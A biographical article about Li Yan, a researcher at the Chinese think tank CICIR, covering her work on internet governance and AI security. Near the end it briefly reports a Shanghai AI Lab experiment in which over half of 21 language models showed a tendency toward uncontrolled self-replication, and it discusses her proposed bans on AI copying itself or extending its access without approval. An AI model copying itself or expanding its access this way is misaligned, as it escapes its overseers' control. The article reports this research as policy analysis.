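# Li Yan (李艳), researcher on cyberspace and technology security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations

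## Who Li Yan is and where she works

Li Yan (李艳) is a Chinese researcher on internet governance, cybersecurity and the security problems that come with new technology. She joined the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR, 中国现代国际关系研究院), a foreign-policy think tank in Beijing, in 2001. Her most recent dated title is director of CICIR's Institute of Science, Technology and Cybersecurity (科技与网络安全研究所), which appears under her November 2025 Global Times article, *在乌镇聆听科技行业青年精英的声音*.

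There is little public information about Li Yan. The fullest account of her early career is a single paragraph, *Li Yan*, which the Institute for Security and Development Policy (ISDP) in Stockholm put online when she was a visiting fellow there in late 2014. The other sources are conference reports, her articles, and the author notes under them, which she or her employer presumably supplied. The notes give her post at the time of publication but not when she started it, so most of the dates in her career show only that she held a job by then.

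### CICIR and the Ministry of State Security

Accounts of CICIR's founding differ by fifteen years. On its website, CICIR said it was founded in 1980, after the State Council (China's cabinet) issued a directive calling for new institutes of international studies. Open Source Center, a US government office that monitored foreign media, gave the same version in its *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). The American political scientist David Shambaugh, in his 2002 survey *China's International Relations Think Tanks*, traced CICIR to a research section of the Communist Party's International Liaison Department that became a full institute in 1965. By his account, CICIR was only given permission to meet foreigners in 1980, and the purpose was to make collecting intelligence easier.

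By 2011 CICIR had 380 researchers and administrators, including 150 research fellows and associate research fellows, in eleven institutes, eight centres and two smaller divisions. About half of these units covered a country or region. The others covered a theme, such as arms control, the world economy or, in Li Yan's case, information. CICIR also published three public journals: the Chinese monthly *Xiandai Guoji Guanxi* (现代国际关系), its English counterpart *Contemporary International Relations*, and a monthly of reference material. Open Source Center found that 53 percent of the Chinese monthly's articles on foreign affairs from June 2009 to December 2010 dealt with the United States or its relations with China. CICIR's own staff wrote only about a quarter of what the monthly printed, so an article there does not necessarily represent CICIR's view.

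CICIR described its work as writing research reports, submitting them to "relevant government departments", publishing in journals, taking on projects for the government, running joint research and exchanges with institutions in China and abroad, and teaching master's and doctoral students. Its description did not mention the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

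Outside accounts give a clearer picture of who reads the reports. Shambaugh named the Party's Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the senior body for foreign policy at the time, as the main customer. Much of CICIR's output was briefings for leaders who were about to travel or receive a visitor, covering the other side's biography, domestic politics and past remarks on China and Taiwan. *China's think tanks* (Lee, 2020), a Korea Times column, recounts a May 2020 newspaper story about an internal CICIR report. The report warned Beijing of a wave of hostility after the coronavirus outbreak that could tip relations with the United States into confrontation.

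It is harder to say how much influence such reports have. More than twenty years ago, Shambaugh thought CICIR's influence had been falling since the mid-1990s, as senior analysts retired or died and the Foreign Ministry came to dominate policy. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy writing, credits CICIR with "significant influence" on the leadership's thinking about foreign policy, but gives no argument for this.

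The evidence for CICIR's tie to the ministry itself is better, though uneven. Chinese media rarely acknowledge the tie. Open Source Center found one exception, a 2009 article in *Liaowang*, a journal of the official Xinhua News Agency, which described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. Open Source Center also noted that Geng Huichang, who became minister of state security in 2007, had been CICIR's president from 1990 to 1993, according to Hong Kong media. It found no other senior ministry official who had worked at CICIR. Some of its other evidence came from two Hong Kong monthlies that it described as prone to sensationalism. Both wrote that CICIR did intelligence research for the ministry, but they disagreed about whether it was the ministry's "Eighth Bureau".

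Joske and Jeon (2025), in *Redesigning state security*, a peer-reviewed study of the ministry's structure, went beyond affiliation. They concluded that CICIR is the outward name of the ministry's Research Bureau, and they had three main pieces of evidence:

- A former Chinese state journalist, in a book on the reform politics of the 1980s, identified a man at a roundtable as a deputy division head in the ministry's 8th Bureau. Outwardly the man was a CICIR researcher.
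- A Xinhua bibliography of 1994 gave the ministry's 11th Bureau as the producer of CICIR's reference monthly.
- A 2013 photograph shows a CICIR vice president speaking in front of a partly hidden caption that gives his title as deputy chief of "a ministry's research bureau".

The bibliography is probably the strongest of these, since it comes from a Chinese state body with no motive to invent the link. The photograph is weaker because its caption doesn't name the ministry. Many accounts still call CICIR the "11th Bureau", but Joske and Jeon could document that number only up to the ministry's reorganisation in 2018 or 2019, when many bureaus changed numbers.

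CICIR's close organisational tie to the ministry is well documented. CICIR is likely a bureau of the ministry, though fewer sources support this. Shambaugh reported that in 1999 the leadership moved CICIR from the ministry back under the Party's Central Committee, which seems to be evidence against its being a bureau. But he also wrote that the ministry was one of CICIR's two superiors and paid most of its bills, and both the *Liaowang* article and the photograph are later than the move.

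Li Yan does not write as an independent academic. Shambaugh saw no truly independent think tank on international relations in China, and he found that analysts in Beijing frequently repeated the Party line in conversation. It would be surprising if she openly broke with government policy under a CICIR byline, and her agreement with that policy is weak evidence of what she privately thinks.

Even so, her articles should not be treated as propaganda. Shambaugh warned against reading these institutes' work that way. He considered them serious research bodies whose journals often gave early notice of policy. For example, the harsh criticism of the United States in China's 2000 defence white paper surprised many analysts, but think-tank journals had made the same points over the previous year. A single article by Li is a much weaker signal than a year of articles by many researchers. It may be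 a trial balloon, or just her opinion.

Her employer's status also doesn't show that she does intelligence work in the sense of recruiting or running sources. The evidence on CICIR concerns the institution and a few of its leaders, and her profile and author notes list only research posts. Her meetings with foreigners are somewhat different from her articles, since think-tank staff, according to Shambaugh, pass what they hear at such meetings to the government and sometimes deliver messages from it. This applies to track 2 dialogues, which are policy talks between non-officials of different countries, and to track 1.5 dialogues, which officials also attend. CICIR also reports to the government through internal and classified channels. If Li Yan writes for those, outsiders can't compare that work with what she publishes.

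### Her research unit

The unit that Li Yan joined in 2001 has more than one name in English. ISDP called it the Institute of Information Security and Social Development in 2014, when she was one of its deputy directors, and Song (2017) used the same name in *Experts emphasize 'balance' in internet governance*, a China Daily report from July of that year. Open Source Center, using CICIR's website, gave the Chinese name in 2011 as 信息与社会发展研究所, literally "institute of information and social development", which doesn't include a word for security. Either CICIR used "security" only in English, or the Chinese name changed after 2011.

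Its director in 2011 was Zhang Li (张力), who also ran CICIR's centre for crisis management. The staff studied how countries protect their information systems and what policies they adopt, how the spread of information technology affects a society, and public opinion on the internet. CICIR's institute for security and arms control and its centre for economic security also listed cybersecurity among their subjects.

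Li Yan's author notes from 2024 and 2025 use the present name, the Institute of Science, Technology and Cybersecurity, so the change came at some point between July 2017 and 2024. No source gives the date or the reason, and none states outright that the old institute became the new one, but this is a fairly safe inference from her career and the overlap in subject. Nothing like the 2011 list of research topics is available for the institute under its present name. The new name drops social development and puts science and technology first. Li's November 2025 article on artificial intelligence and the rivalry between China and the United States fits the new name better than the old one.

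### Internet governance

Li Yan spent the first part of her career studying internet governance, meaning the rules, bodies and procedures by which people manage the internet's technical resources and its uses across borders. The technical side is fairly narrow: somebody must keep registers so that no two holders have the same domain name or network address, and write standards so that equipment from different makers follows the same protocols. Managing the internet's uses is a much broader task that covers crime, content, personal data and attacks on networks.

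People in the field have long disagreed about who should make decisions. In the multistakeholder model, companies, engineers, civil groups and governments decide together. The usual example is ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates domain names, where governments advise through a committee but do not make the final decisions. In the multilateral model, states decide among themselves, as in the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency where each member state has one vote.

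Supporters of the multistakeholder model argue that the people who run the networks understand them best, and that sharing decisions among many groups keeps any one government from taking control. Critics reply that the companies and engineers who take part come mostly from rich countries, and that ICANN is subject to American law. Until 2016, ICANN did part of its work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which made the complaint hard to dismiss. The multilateral model gives a small country the same formal vote as the United States, but it excludes many of the people who build the network and gives governments that censor more power over it.

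The United States and most of its allies have favoured the multistakeholder model. China has favoured a larger role for states, arguing that each has sovereignty over the internet inside its borders. Chinese officials accept that companies and engineers should take part, so the practical dispute is largely about which decisions belong to governments.

### Other people named Li Yan

Several Chinese names become "Li Yan" in English, and the person most easily confused with her also works at CICIR. The commentary site China-US Focus has an author page, *Li Yan*, for the director of the President's Office at CICIR. That author's articles from January 2025 to March 2026 are about American politics and foreign policy: Donald Trump's diplomacy, polarisation between the parties, and Washington's allies. The author is probably 李岩, a CICIR specialist on the United States, but China-US Focus doesn't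 give the name in Chinese characters and the match is unconfirmed.

The two Li Yans usually write about different subjects, but not always. In January 2025 the China-US Focus author discussed "effective accelerationism", the belief among some technology leaders that progress, especially in AI, should be as fast as possible. A month later the same author wrote about three conferences in Europe, including an AI summit. Anyone searching for the views of Li Yan of CICIR on AI could credit either piece to the wrong person. The author's position is a better guide than the subject, and an English article whose author directs the President's Office should not be included in this Li Yan's list of publications.

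The third Li Yan also writes her name 李艳, so the Chinese characters don't distinguish her from the CICIR researcher. She is an associate professor at Northwest University of Political Science and Law in Xi'an. According to her staff page, *李艳 副教授*, she has a doctorate in law and works on intellectual property, unfair competition and cyber law. She has published two monographs and more than twenty papers, and has translated a book on the valuation of intellectual property. A paper by 李艳 on patents or unfair competition is almost certainly hers. Cyber law borders on internet governance, so for papers on that subject the reader has to check whether the author's affiliation is the law university in Xi'an or CICIR in Beijing.

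## Education and internet governance research, from 2001 to the 2010s

Li Yan studied economics before working on internet governance. According to ISDP, she has a bachelor's degree in international trade and a master's in geographical economics from Lanzhou University, in north-western China. In late 2014 she was studying for a doctorate in information security, presumably while working at CICIR, which she had joined thirteen years earlier. ISDP did not name the university, and the sources consulted do not show whether she finished the doctorate.

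There is almost no information about her first decade at CICIR. By November 2014 she was a deputy director of the Institute of Information Security and Social Development, in charge of its research on internet governance. The sources consulted do not give the year of her promotion. She still had the title in July 2017, when Song reported on a speech she gave in Beijing.

### The dispute over internet governance in 2014

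Li spent November and December 2014 at ISDP in Stockholm, where her subject was "New trends of Internet Governance and the role of China". Governments had been arguing more openly about internet governance since December 2012, when they split at a United Nations telecommunications conference in Dubai (WCIT-12). The University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *Global Internet Governance after WCIT-12 and China's Choice* describes the multistakeholder and multilateral models as the two competing visions after that conference.

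In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about American surveillance. They included details of PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from American internet companies. The documents made it harder for the United States to present itself as a neutral overseer of the internet, though they had little to do with domain names. Li Yuxiao, secretary general of the China Association of Cyberspace Security, wrote in *Make Efforts for the Construction of International Cyber Space Rules* (2016) that PRISM had deepened distrust between countries.

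The United States announced on 14 March 2014 that it would transfer the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) to the "global Internet community", as Han Liyun of the China Internet Network Information Center told the Shanghai Forum roundtable *Security and Governance of Global Cyberspace* (2016). IANA is the work of keeping the internet's central registers, which ICANN did under its American contract. The offer addressed China's complaint about American control, but Washington said it would not accept the government-led or intergovernmental replacement that China preferred.

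When Li was in Stockholm, the terms of the transfer were still unsettled. One group had to propose who would supervise IANA after the US government gave up that role, and another had to propose how to hold ICANN to account. ICANN's board did not adopt their proposals until March 2016.

China had also failed to get the word "multilateral" into the final document of NetMundial, a large conference on internet governance that Brazil hosted in April 2014. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, China pushed hard there for "multilateral" governance. China, Russia, Iran, India and several other countries refused to sign the document. In July, Xi Jinping told Brazil's Congress that no country should use technology to violate another's "information sovereignty" and called for a "multilateral, democratic and transparent" system.

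China held its own event, the first World Internet Conference, in Wuzhen in November 2014, the month Li arrived in Sweden. A reading list from the online magazine ChinaFile includes the draft "Wuzhen Declaration" and a hostile TechCrunch article about China's attempt to get attendees to ratify it. The conference closed without adopting the draft.

Some Chinese scholars thought events favoured China regardless. Shi Anbin of Tsinghua University appeared on Chinese state television on 8 December 2014 to discuss Snowden, Wuzhen and the power of American technology companies. According to the university's summary, *Professor SHI Anbin speaks on CCTV about the Global Internet Governance*, these events marked the collapse of the American idea of "internet freedom", while China's idea of internet sovereignty was gaining support around the world.

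### Li's 2015 paper on reform

ISDP published Li's *Reforming Internet Governance and the Role of China* in its Focus Asia series on 4 February 2015. The paper almost certainly came out of her fellowship, since it covers the same subject and appeared soon after she left. In August the online repository eSocialSciences reissued it as a working paper. It is the only work on internet governance from these years confirmed as hers in the sources consulted. Given her job, she probably wrote others in Chinese.

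Li asked how the system for governing the internet was changing, what stood in the way of reform, and what China should do. She started from the observation that both states and non-state actors were trying to influence how the internet is governed. She argued that China had an important role in the reform, and in the abstract she recommended that it do three things:

- correct the "misconception" that its approach to internet governance is "state-centric"
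- work for greater international cooperation
- promote further reform of institutions such as ICANN

Li's account is more cautious than Shi's. If the argument for sovereignty had already been gaining acceptance, China would have had less need to explain itself. Li treated China's reputation as a problem to fix, which seems the better reading of a year in which China failed both to get its preferred word into the NetMundial text and to have its declaration adopted at Wuzhen.

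The abstract gives her recommendations without the reasoning behind them. Her recommendation on ICANN seems moderate, because she called for reforming the organisation while other critics of American control wanted to bypass it. India, for example, had proposed a UN committee for internet policy. Working through ICANN was more realistic, because Washington had ruled out an intergovernmental successor for IANA. It also fitted what China was already doing. During the 2000s China had strengthened its domestic domain name system and taken an active part in international debates on Chinese-character domain names, and it later became more assertive inside ICANN.

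But almost everyone wanted to reform ICANN in early 2015. Supporters of the multistakeholder model wanted to give companies, engineers and civil groups more power over ICANN's board, while a government could use "reform" to mean more power for governments. The abstract doesn't show which meaning Li had in mind, and a supporter of either model could have agreed with her recommendation as worded.

### Is China's approach "state-centric"?

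Li Yan was right to speak of a misconception, at least if "state-centric" means that only governments may take part. Li Yuxiao, who was closer to official policy, wrote in 2016 that internet governance "should also involve multiple parties", and he counted the Wuzhen conference among the "multi-stakeholder" platforms for dialogue.

The label "state-centric" is fair if it means that governments should have final authority. Xi again called for a "multilateral" system at the second Wuzhen conference in December 2015. The China scholar Rogier Creemers, writing for China-US Focus in April 2016, traced the disagreement to different ideas about the state. In his account, Western views of the internet assume that there are legitimate legal limits to state power, while successive Chinese governments have concluded from history that national power and prosperity need a strong state. He concluded that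 a dominant state role in regulating cyberspace seems natural from a Chinese perspective but unthinkable to many in the West. He added that the Chinese government worried about the subversive potential of information technology and saw the internet as a "battlefield" in its relations with the United States.

Supporters of the multistakeholder model object that letting other groups attend is very different from letting them make decisions. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group that studies the field, made this point about a later Wuzhen conference with about 1,600 participants. It called the conference an "invitation-only, state-directed event" where a few chosen executives met provincial and national party officials, and said China's leaders used it to promote a state-led internet to a global audience. In a more sympathetic commentary on the 2015 conference, the Indian think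 tank ORF also conceded that the organisers needed to make room for more diverse views.

This objection is strong because counting the companies that take part shows little about who sets the agenda or can block a decision, and the Chinese model gives governments the advantage in both. Li's abstract does not answer it. She came closer to answering it much later, in an October 2026 article on the governance of technology, where she argued that states lead in practice even under the multistakeholder idea, and that companies and social organisations get much of their authority from states.

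Li's defence had changed since 2015. She now held that every system is ultimately state-centric, so she no longer needed to show that outsiders had misjudged China. ICANN's years under the American contract give her some support, but ICANN kept running the registers after the contract ended, which is hard to explain if its authority came mainly from the contract. Her argument is stronger for emergencies and law enforcement, where companies and engineers cannot substitute for government powers.

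### Dialogues with foreign counterparts

Li also took part in the kind of international exchange she recommended. ISDP wrote in 2014 that she was "actively involved" in bilateral dialogues on cybersecurity and internet governance. It listed UK-China internet roundtables, US-China and EU-China dialogues, and a "CICIR-IISES Corporation Research Forum". "Corporation" is probably a mistake for "cooperation". ISDP did not spell out IISES, and it is unclear which organisation it meant.

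ISDP gave no dates for these meetings and did not say whether Li spoke at them, helped to organise them, or simply attended. It also did not say whether officials were present, so the list does not show which meetings were track 1.5 and which were track 2.

China had a practical reason to put effort into talks of this kind. Li Yuxiao argued that power over the internet was spreading among more countries, so rules were more likely to come from agreements between pairs of governments. He gave particular weight to China and the United States, which by December 2015 together had about 950 million of the world's 3.37 billion internet users and the ten internet companies with the highest market value. He denied that China wanted the two countries to run the internet together. He also thought they had long distrusted each other on the subject, with Washington accusing China of cyber espionage and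 Beijing pointing to PRISM.

Li's colleague Tang Lan worked on the same problems with an American scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank. Their joint paper examined how each country saw the other's interests in cyberspace. The American co-author reported for CFR that they found wide gaps on internet governance, cybersecurity and supply chain security. The paper came after China committed in September 2015 not to engage in cyber-enabled economic espionage, a commitment many people in the United States still doubted. Li had no known part in the paper, but it gives an idea of what CICIR discussed with American counterparts in those years.

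### The 2017 speech in Beijing

In the sources consulted, Li's next public remarks on internet governance come from her speech in Beijing on 12 July 2017. China Daily's headline was about experts who wanted "balance" in internet governance, but the article quoted Li on uncertainty. She told the audience never to "belittle the power of technologies and cognition". She said nobody could see what changes the internet might bring over the next ten years or predict "what new norms technologies would offer". She also declined to predict whether the structure of internet governance would undergo "revolutionary changes".

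By then, the reform under way during her fellowship was over, and ICANN had been free of its contract with the US government for about nine months. In 2015 Li had written about which institutions China should help to reform, but in the quoted part of the 2017 speech she focused more on how new technology might change the rules.

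## Directing technology and cybersecurity research, and writing on AI

Li Yan was probably running CICIR's Institute of Science, Technology and Cybersecurity by May 2024, and she had the full title of director by November 2025. The China Social Sciences Network, a website of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, listed her as executive director (执行所长) in the author note to a short piece on AI governance published on 11 May 2024. An executive director usually runs a Chinese institute day to day, either because the director has other duties or the director's post is empty. The website used the same title on 1 August 2024, when it added the piece to the collection *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* (2024), though it may have copied the title from May.

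She was probably promoted to director (所长), the title under her Global Times article, between August 2024 and November 2025. She still had the post in June 2026, when she appeared as "Director and Research Professor" in *Global AI Innovative Governance*, the first issue of a serial from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) in Shanghai. "Research professor" was probably not a second promotion, because it is a common translation of 研究员, the top grade for researchers in Chinese institutes, which she already had in May 2024.

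The sources consulted have no information about her posts between July 2017, when she was still a deputy director, and May 2024, or about any conference roles since the institute took its present name. Her Global Times article about the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen reads as if she had been in the audience, but she did not mention speaking or chairing a session.

### "Sense of security" and "securitization"

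In 2024 Li published a research article, "Artificial Intelligence and National Security: From 'Sense of Security' to 'Securitization'". It appeared in 智能物联技术, a journal of the 52nd research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence electronics company. In the abstract, Li separated two questions. The first is why AI matters to national security and what effects it has. She called this the problem of "sense of security" (安全感), ordinary Chinese for the feeling of being safe. The second is how to protect national security in the field of AI, which she called "securitization" (安全化).

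The second question leads to what she called capacity building. Protecting national security requires the ability to design and control a process for dealing with AI's dangers, as well as an awareness that AI matters. Li thought practice had moved ahead of research. Scholars had not yet sorted and tested the lessons, and too few analytical frameworks could guide practical work. She set out to supply one by combining national security theory with the characteristics of governing new technology. The abstract has no examples of the capacities she wanted, so it gives little idea of how useful the framework would be to officials.

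In international relations theory, "securitization" usually has a different meaning, which comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan who studied how issues become security issues. In their account, a leader presents something as a threat to survival, and if an audience accepts the claim, the leader can take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. If a government declared foreign AI models a mortal danger and banned them by decree, these scholars would ask who made the claim and why people accepted it. Wæver thought it was generally better to move issues back into ordinary politics.

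Li's colleague Han Liqun used the word in roughly this critical sense in a 2022 article on non-traditional security, writing that states were "securitizing" and "weaponizing" more and more issues and using them to compete with one another. Li's 安全化 is closer to "making secure". The English version of her abstract translates it as "security" in one place and "securitization" in another.

Li's first step, in which analysts establish that AI is a matter of national security, is what the Copenhagen School calls securitization. Her abstract includes no step at which they might decide that some use of AI is not a security matter and leave it to ordinary regulators. This is a weakness because the second step gives somebody the power to act on whatever the first step identifies as a security matter.

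She did take up this danger two years later, in a June 2026 article for CGAIG. She warned that governments encourage "techno-nationalism" and break up supply chains and technical standards when they stretch the concept of national security too far or use it as a political tool. Her example was the US Department of War's decision to put the AI company Anthropic on a restricted list, and she gave none from China. By her account, Anthropic had refused to provide its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance.

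### Risk and uncertainty in the May 2024 piece

In a May 2024 piece, Li defended the Global AI Governance Initiative, a policy statement that Xi Jinping announced the previous October. The initiative affirms every country's equal right to develop AI, opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back, and supports discussing a UN body for AI. It also calls for tiered risk testing and for keeping AI under human control. Li praised it as concise and said it covered almost every area of AI governance. An editor compiled the piece, so the wording may not be entirely hers.

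She mostly added points about uncertainty, as in her 2017 speech. She said nobody could be sure where AI would lead, and that people should treat a risk as high if they cannot anticipate it. She wanted specialists from different fields to break the risks down by level: the technology, its applications, the rules, and the effect of the whole process on society. She said government departments should set standards and carry out technical assessments, but stay flexible and learn from feedback.

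She did not conclude that development should slow down. She was also worried that poorer countries would fall further behind, and said AI should not be a "winner takes all" contest. She thought developing countries should study AI and take part in the technological revolution early if they wanted any control over what happened to them.

Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences put more weight on danger in *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]*, arguing that the initiative's main purpose was to prevent risk. But Lang's remedy was similar to the one in Li's research article. Lang argued that a risk that troubles one country may not trouble another with strong security capabilities, which can "embrace" risk instead of fearing it. This is a sensible approach to deepfakes or ordinary cyberattacks, where better detection and defence help. It is less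 reassuring for AI systems that people may not be able to control at all, a danger Li wrote about later.

### The "six little dragons" in Wuzhen

Li's Global Times article was about a talk at the 2025 Wuzhen conference among young technology leaders from the "six little dragons" (六小龙), a nickname for six companies from Hangzhou, the capital of Wuzhen's province: DeepSeek, which develops language models; the robot makers Unitree and DEEP Robotics; BrainCo, which works on brain-computer interfaces; the video game studio Game Science; and Manycore Tech, which makes 3D design software. The name recalls the "four little dragons", a Chinese term for Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in their years of rapid growth.

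Li praised the speakers for what she called "technological long-termism" (技术长期主义), meaning patience in developing technology. The term has little to do with longtermism in moral philosophy, which is about how much weight to give people in the far future. Li argued that the transformation would take a long time because AI was still at an early stage and society would restrain it in various ways. In her view, companies should therefore treat AI as a complex system that needs years of investment, work across disciplines and alignment with social values. She thought this attitude would protect the industry from shallow work and bubbles.

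She judged the speakers to be patient from what they said on stage, which is weak evidence because founders have good reasons to sound patient and responsible in front of an official audience. She also seems to describe a different timescale in the June 2026 article, where she wrote that AI was changing over months, weeks or even days and that governments could not keep up. The two views are compatible if society takes decades to absorb a technology that improves every month, but in that case patience is better advice for investors than for regulators.

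Li also compared China with the United States in the article. She credited the United States with traditional advantages in basic research, top talent and capital markets, which kept it ahead in original algorithms and chip design. China's strengths, she wrote, were its many uses for AI, large amounts of data and engineering ability, which helped it bring AI into industry quickly. She said the rivalry also involved innovation systems, talent policies and cultural soft power.

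The part about chips and capital still looked right in 2026. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Hass (2026) described large private investment as the main driver of American AI innovation and state planning as the main driver of China's. The podcast also covered Chinese policymakers' incentives to pursue a fully self-reliant semiconductor supply chain, an expensive goal that makes most sense for a country that cannot count on foreign chips. Li's list of Chinese strengths omits state planning, although she did cite policy as one reason for the young founders' success.

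Li's division between American invention and Chinese application is too simple. DeepSeek, one of the companies she praised, builds its own models. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wrote in 2026 about "frontier" laboratories in both countries, naming DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as the Chinese examples. The United States may still be ahead in basic research, but China is competing there too. It is also doubtful that data gives China an advantage in language models, which learn largely from public text that companies in either country can collect. Data may help China more in robotics and manufacturing.

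### Loss of control and talks with the United States

Li was much more critical of the United States in an interview from about the same time. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, summarised the interview in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, published after the Asia-Pacific summit of early November 2025. Li said that Washington saw China's rise as a "tech war", and compared this to its earlier efforts to contain the Soviet Union and Japan. She said that the United States had included cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to influence how people think, in its military planning since 2015, and that AI models with an ideological slant now made such operations subtler and wider-reaching. She described China's policy as self-reliance in technology, economic openness and supervision of risk.

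In the same interview she warned of two global dangers. One was that people could lose control of advanced AI systems that learn by themselves. The other was that uncertainty about technology could lead great powers to misjudge each other and slide into a confrontation they could not stop. She thought the second called for effective crisis management.

Li's warning is notable because she publicly discussed loss of control as a serious risk while heading a technology institute at a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. But this doesn't show that the ministry or the leadership shares her concern, and she combined the warning with criticism of Washington that closely fits official policy.

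Her concern about misjudgment gives China and the United States a reason to talk even if neither trusts the other. In June 2026 she wrote that military use of AI shortens the time commanders have to decide, lowers the threshold for conflict, and makes a small clash more likely to grow into a large one. She did not discuss bilateral talks in that article, although Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI. According to Xiao, the two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, and the new dialogue was still to come in September 2026. Xiao expected it to help with shared risks and keep competition from causing a crisis, but not to end the competition, which is close to what Li had asked for.

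### The 2026 article on global governance

Li's article for CGAIG is the fullest statement of her views on AI. She argued that demand for global governance was growing much faster than supply. There were already more than 50 sets of initiatives, pledges and voluntary norms, but most were not binding. Governments could not detect and respond to new risks quickly enough, and negotiations took years. Developing countries also had too little say.

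She gave three reasons for this gap. First, AI can learn and act in ways that earlier technologies could not, so there is no proven model for governing it. Second, rivalry makes states reluctant to share data or assess risks together. The third reason is the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody can foresee what a technology will do, and by the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

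Li then described four conflicts that make agreement hard:

- Strict controls can hold back innovation, and weak ones let risks build up. She noted that critics accuse the EU's AI Act of the first and American policy of the second.
- AI risks cross borders, but states and companies want different things from any common rules.
- Each state puts its own security first, which can damage the security of everyone.
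- Countries agree on broad ethical principles and then interpret them differently.

She proposed lowering expectations and starting with the issues on which states agree most. Small technical projects, such as shared methods for testing models, could build enough trust for larger agreements. A "core governance circle" of like-minded countries would go first, and others could join later. This plan is in tension with her complaint in the 2025 interview that the United States worked with a small group of allies and excluded others. She could reply that her circle is meant to grow, but American officials could defend their group in the same way.

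Li included human oversight of autonomous weapons among the topics ready for early cooperation, but cooperation on it may be harder than she thought. In the same issue of the serial, Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China described states as seriously polarised over such weapons, including over whether to sign a treaty.

The old dispute over internet governance also reappears in the article. Li gave the United Nations the leading role and counted a shift from multistakeholder to "multilateral-led" processes as progress. She still wanted companies and researchers to take part, and wrote that the technical community can rise above national interests. The American government has rejected the UN's role. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies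 to assert centralized control", according to *AI Safety in China #23*. Given that opposition, the small projects Li proposed look more achievable than the UN-led system she wanted them to produce.

### Red lines for dangerous AI

Li was less willing to compromise on extreme risks, and wanted "rigid" red lines. A system would cross one if it created a credible path to mass casualties, societal collapse, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence. Its developers would then have to stop research and deployment at once, and a third party would investigate. She also proposed yellow lines, below the red ones, for unusual capabilities or behaviour. Crossing one would lead to a full assessment, closer monitoring and limits on use.

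She also wanted international prohibitions on:

- lethal attacks by autonomous weapons without human supervision
- large-scale destructive cyberattacks that AI carries out by itself
- the use of AI to design, make or spread dangerous biological agents or technology for weapons of mass destruction
- the use of AI for large-scale political deception, forged identities, manipulation of public opinion and "social division"
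- AI copying or improving itself, or extending its own access across computer systems, without human approval.

These proposals go further than the 2023 initiative she had praised, which called for risk testing and human control but set no point at which research must stop.

The concern about self-copying has some experimental support. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 language models in situations that gave them a reason to replicate, such as a surge in demand or a cut in their computing resources. Over half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers chose situations that might prompt copying, so the result doesn't show how often models would copy themselves in ordinary use.

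Li did not name the third party that would investigate, or explain how it would get access to a company's or an army's systems. It is also unclear how anyone would know in time that a model had crossed a red line, given her view that nobody can fully predict what AI will do. The proposal is still worth pursuing because testing can find some dangerous capabilities before release, but a model that passes may not be safe.

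The prohibition on "social division" is the hardest to defend. Inspectors can check whether a model can help make a pathogen, but whether a message divides society is a political judgment. A government that censors could use such a rule against its critics.
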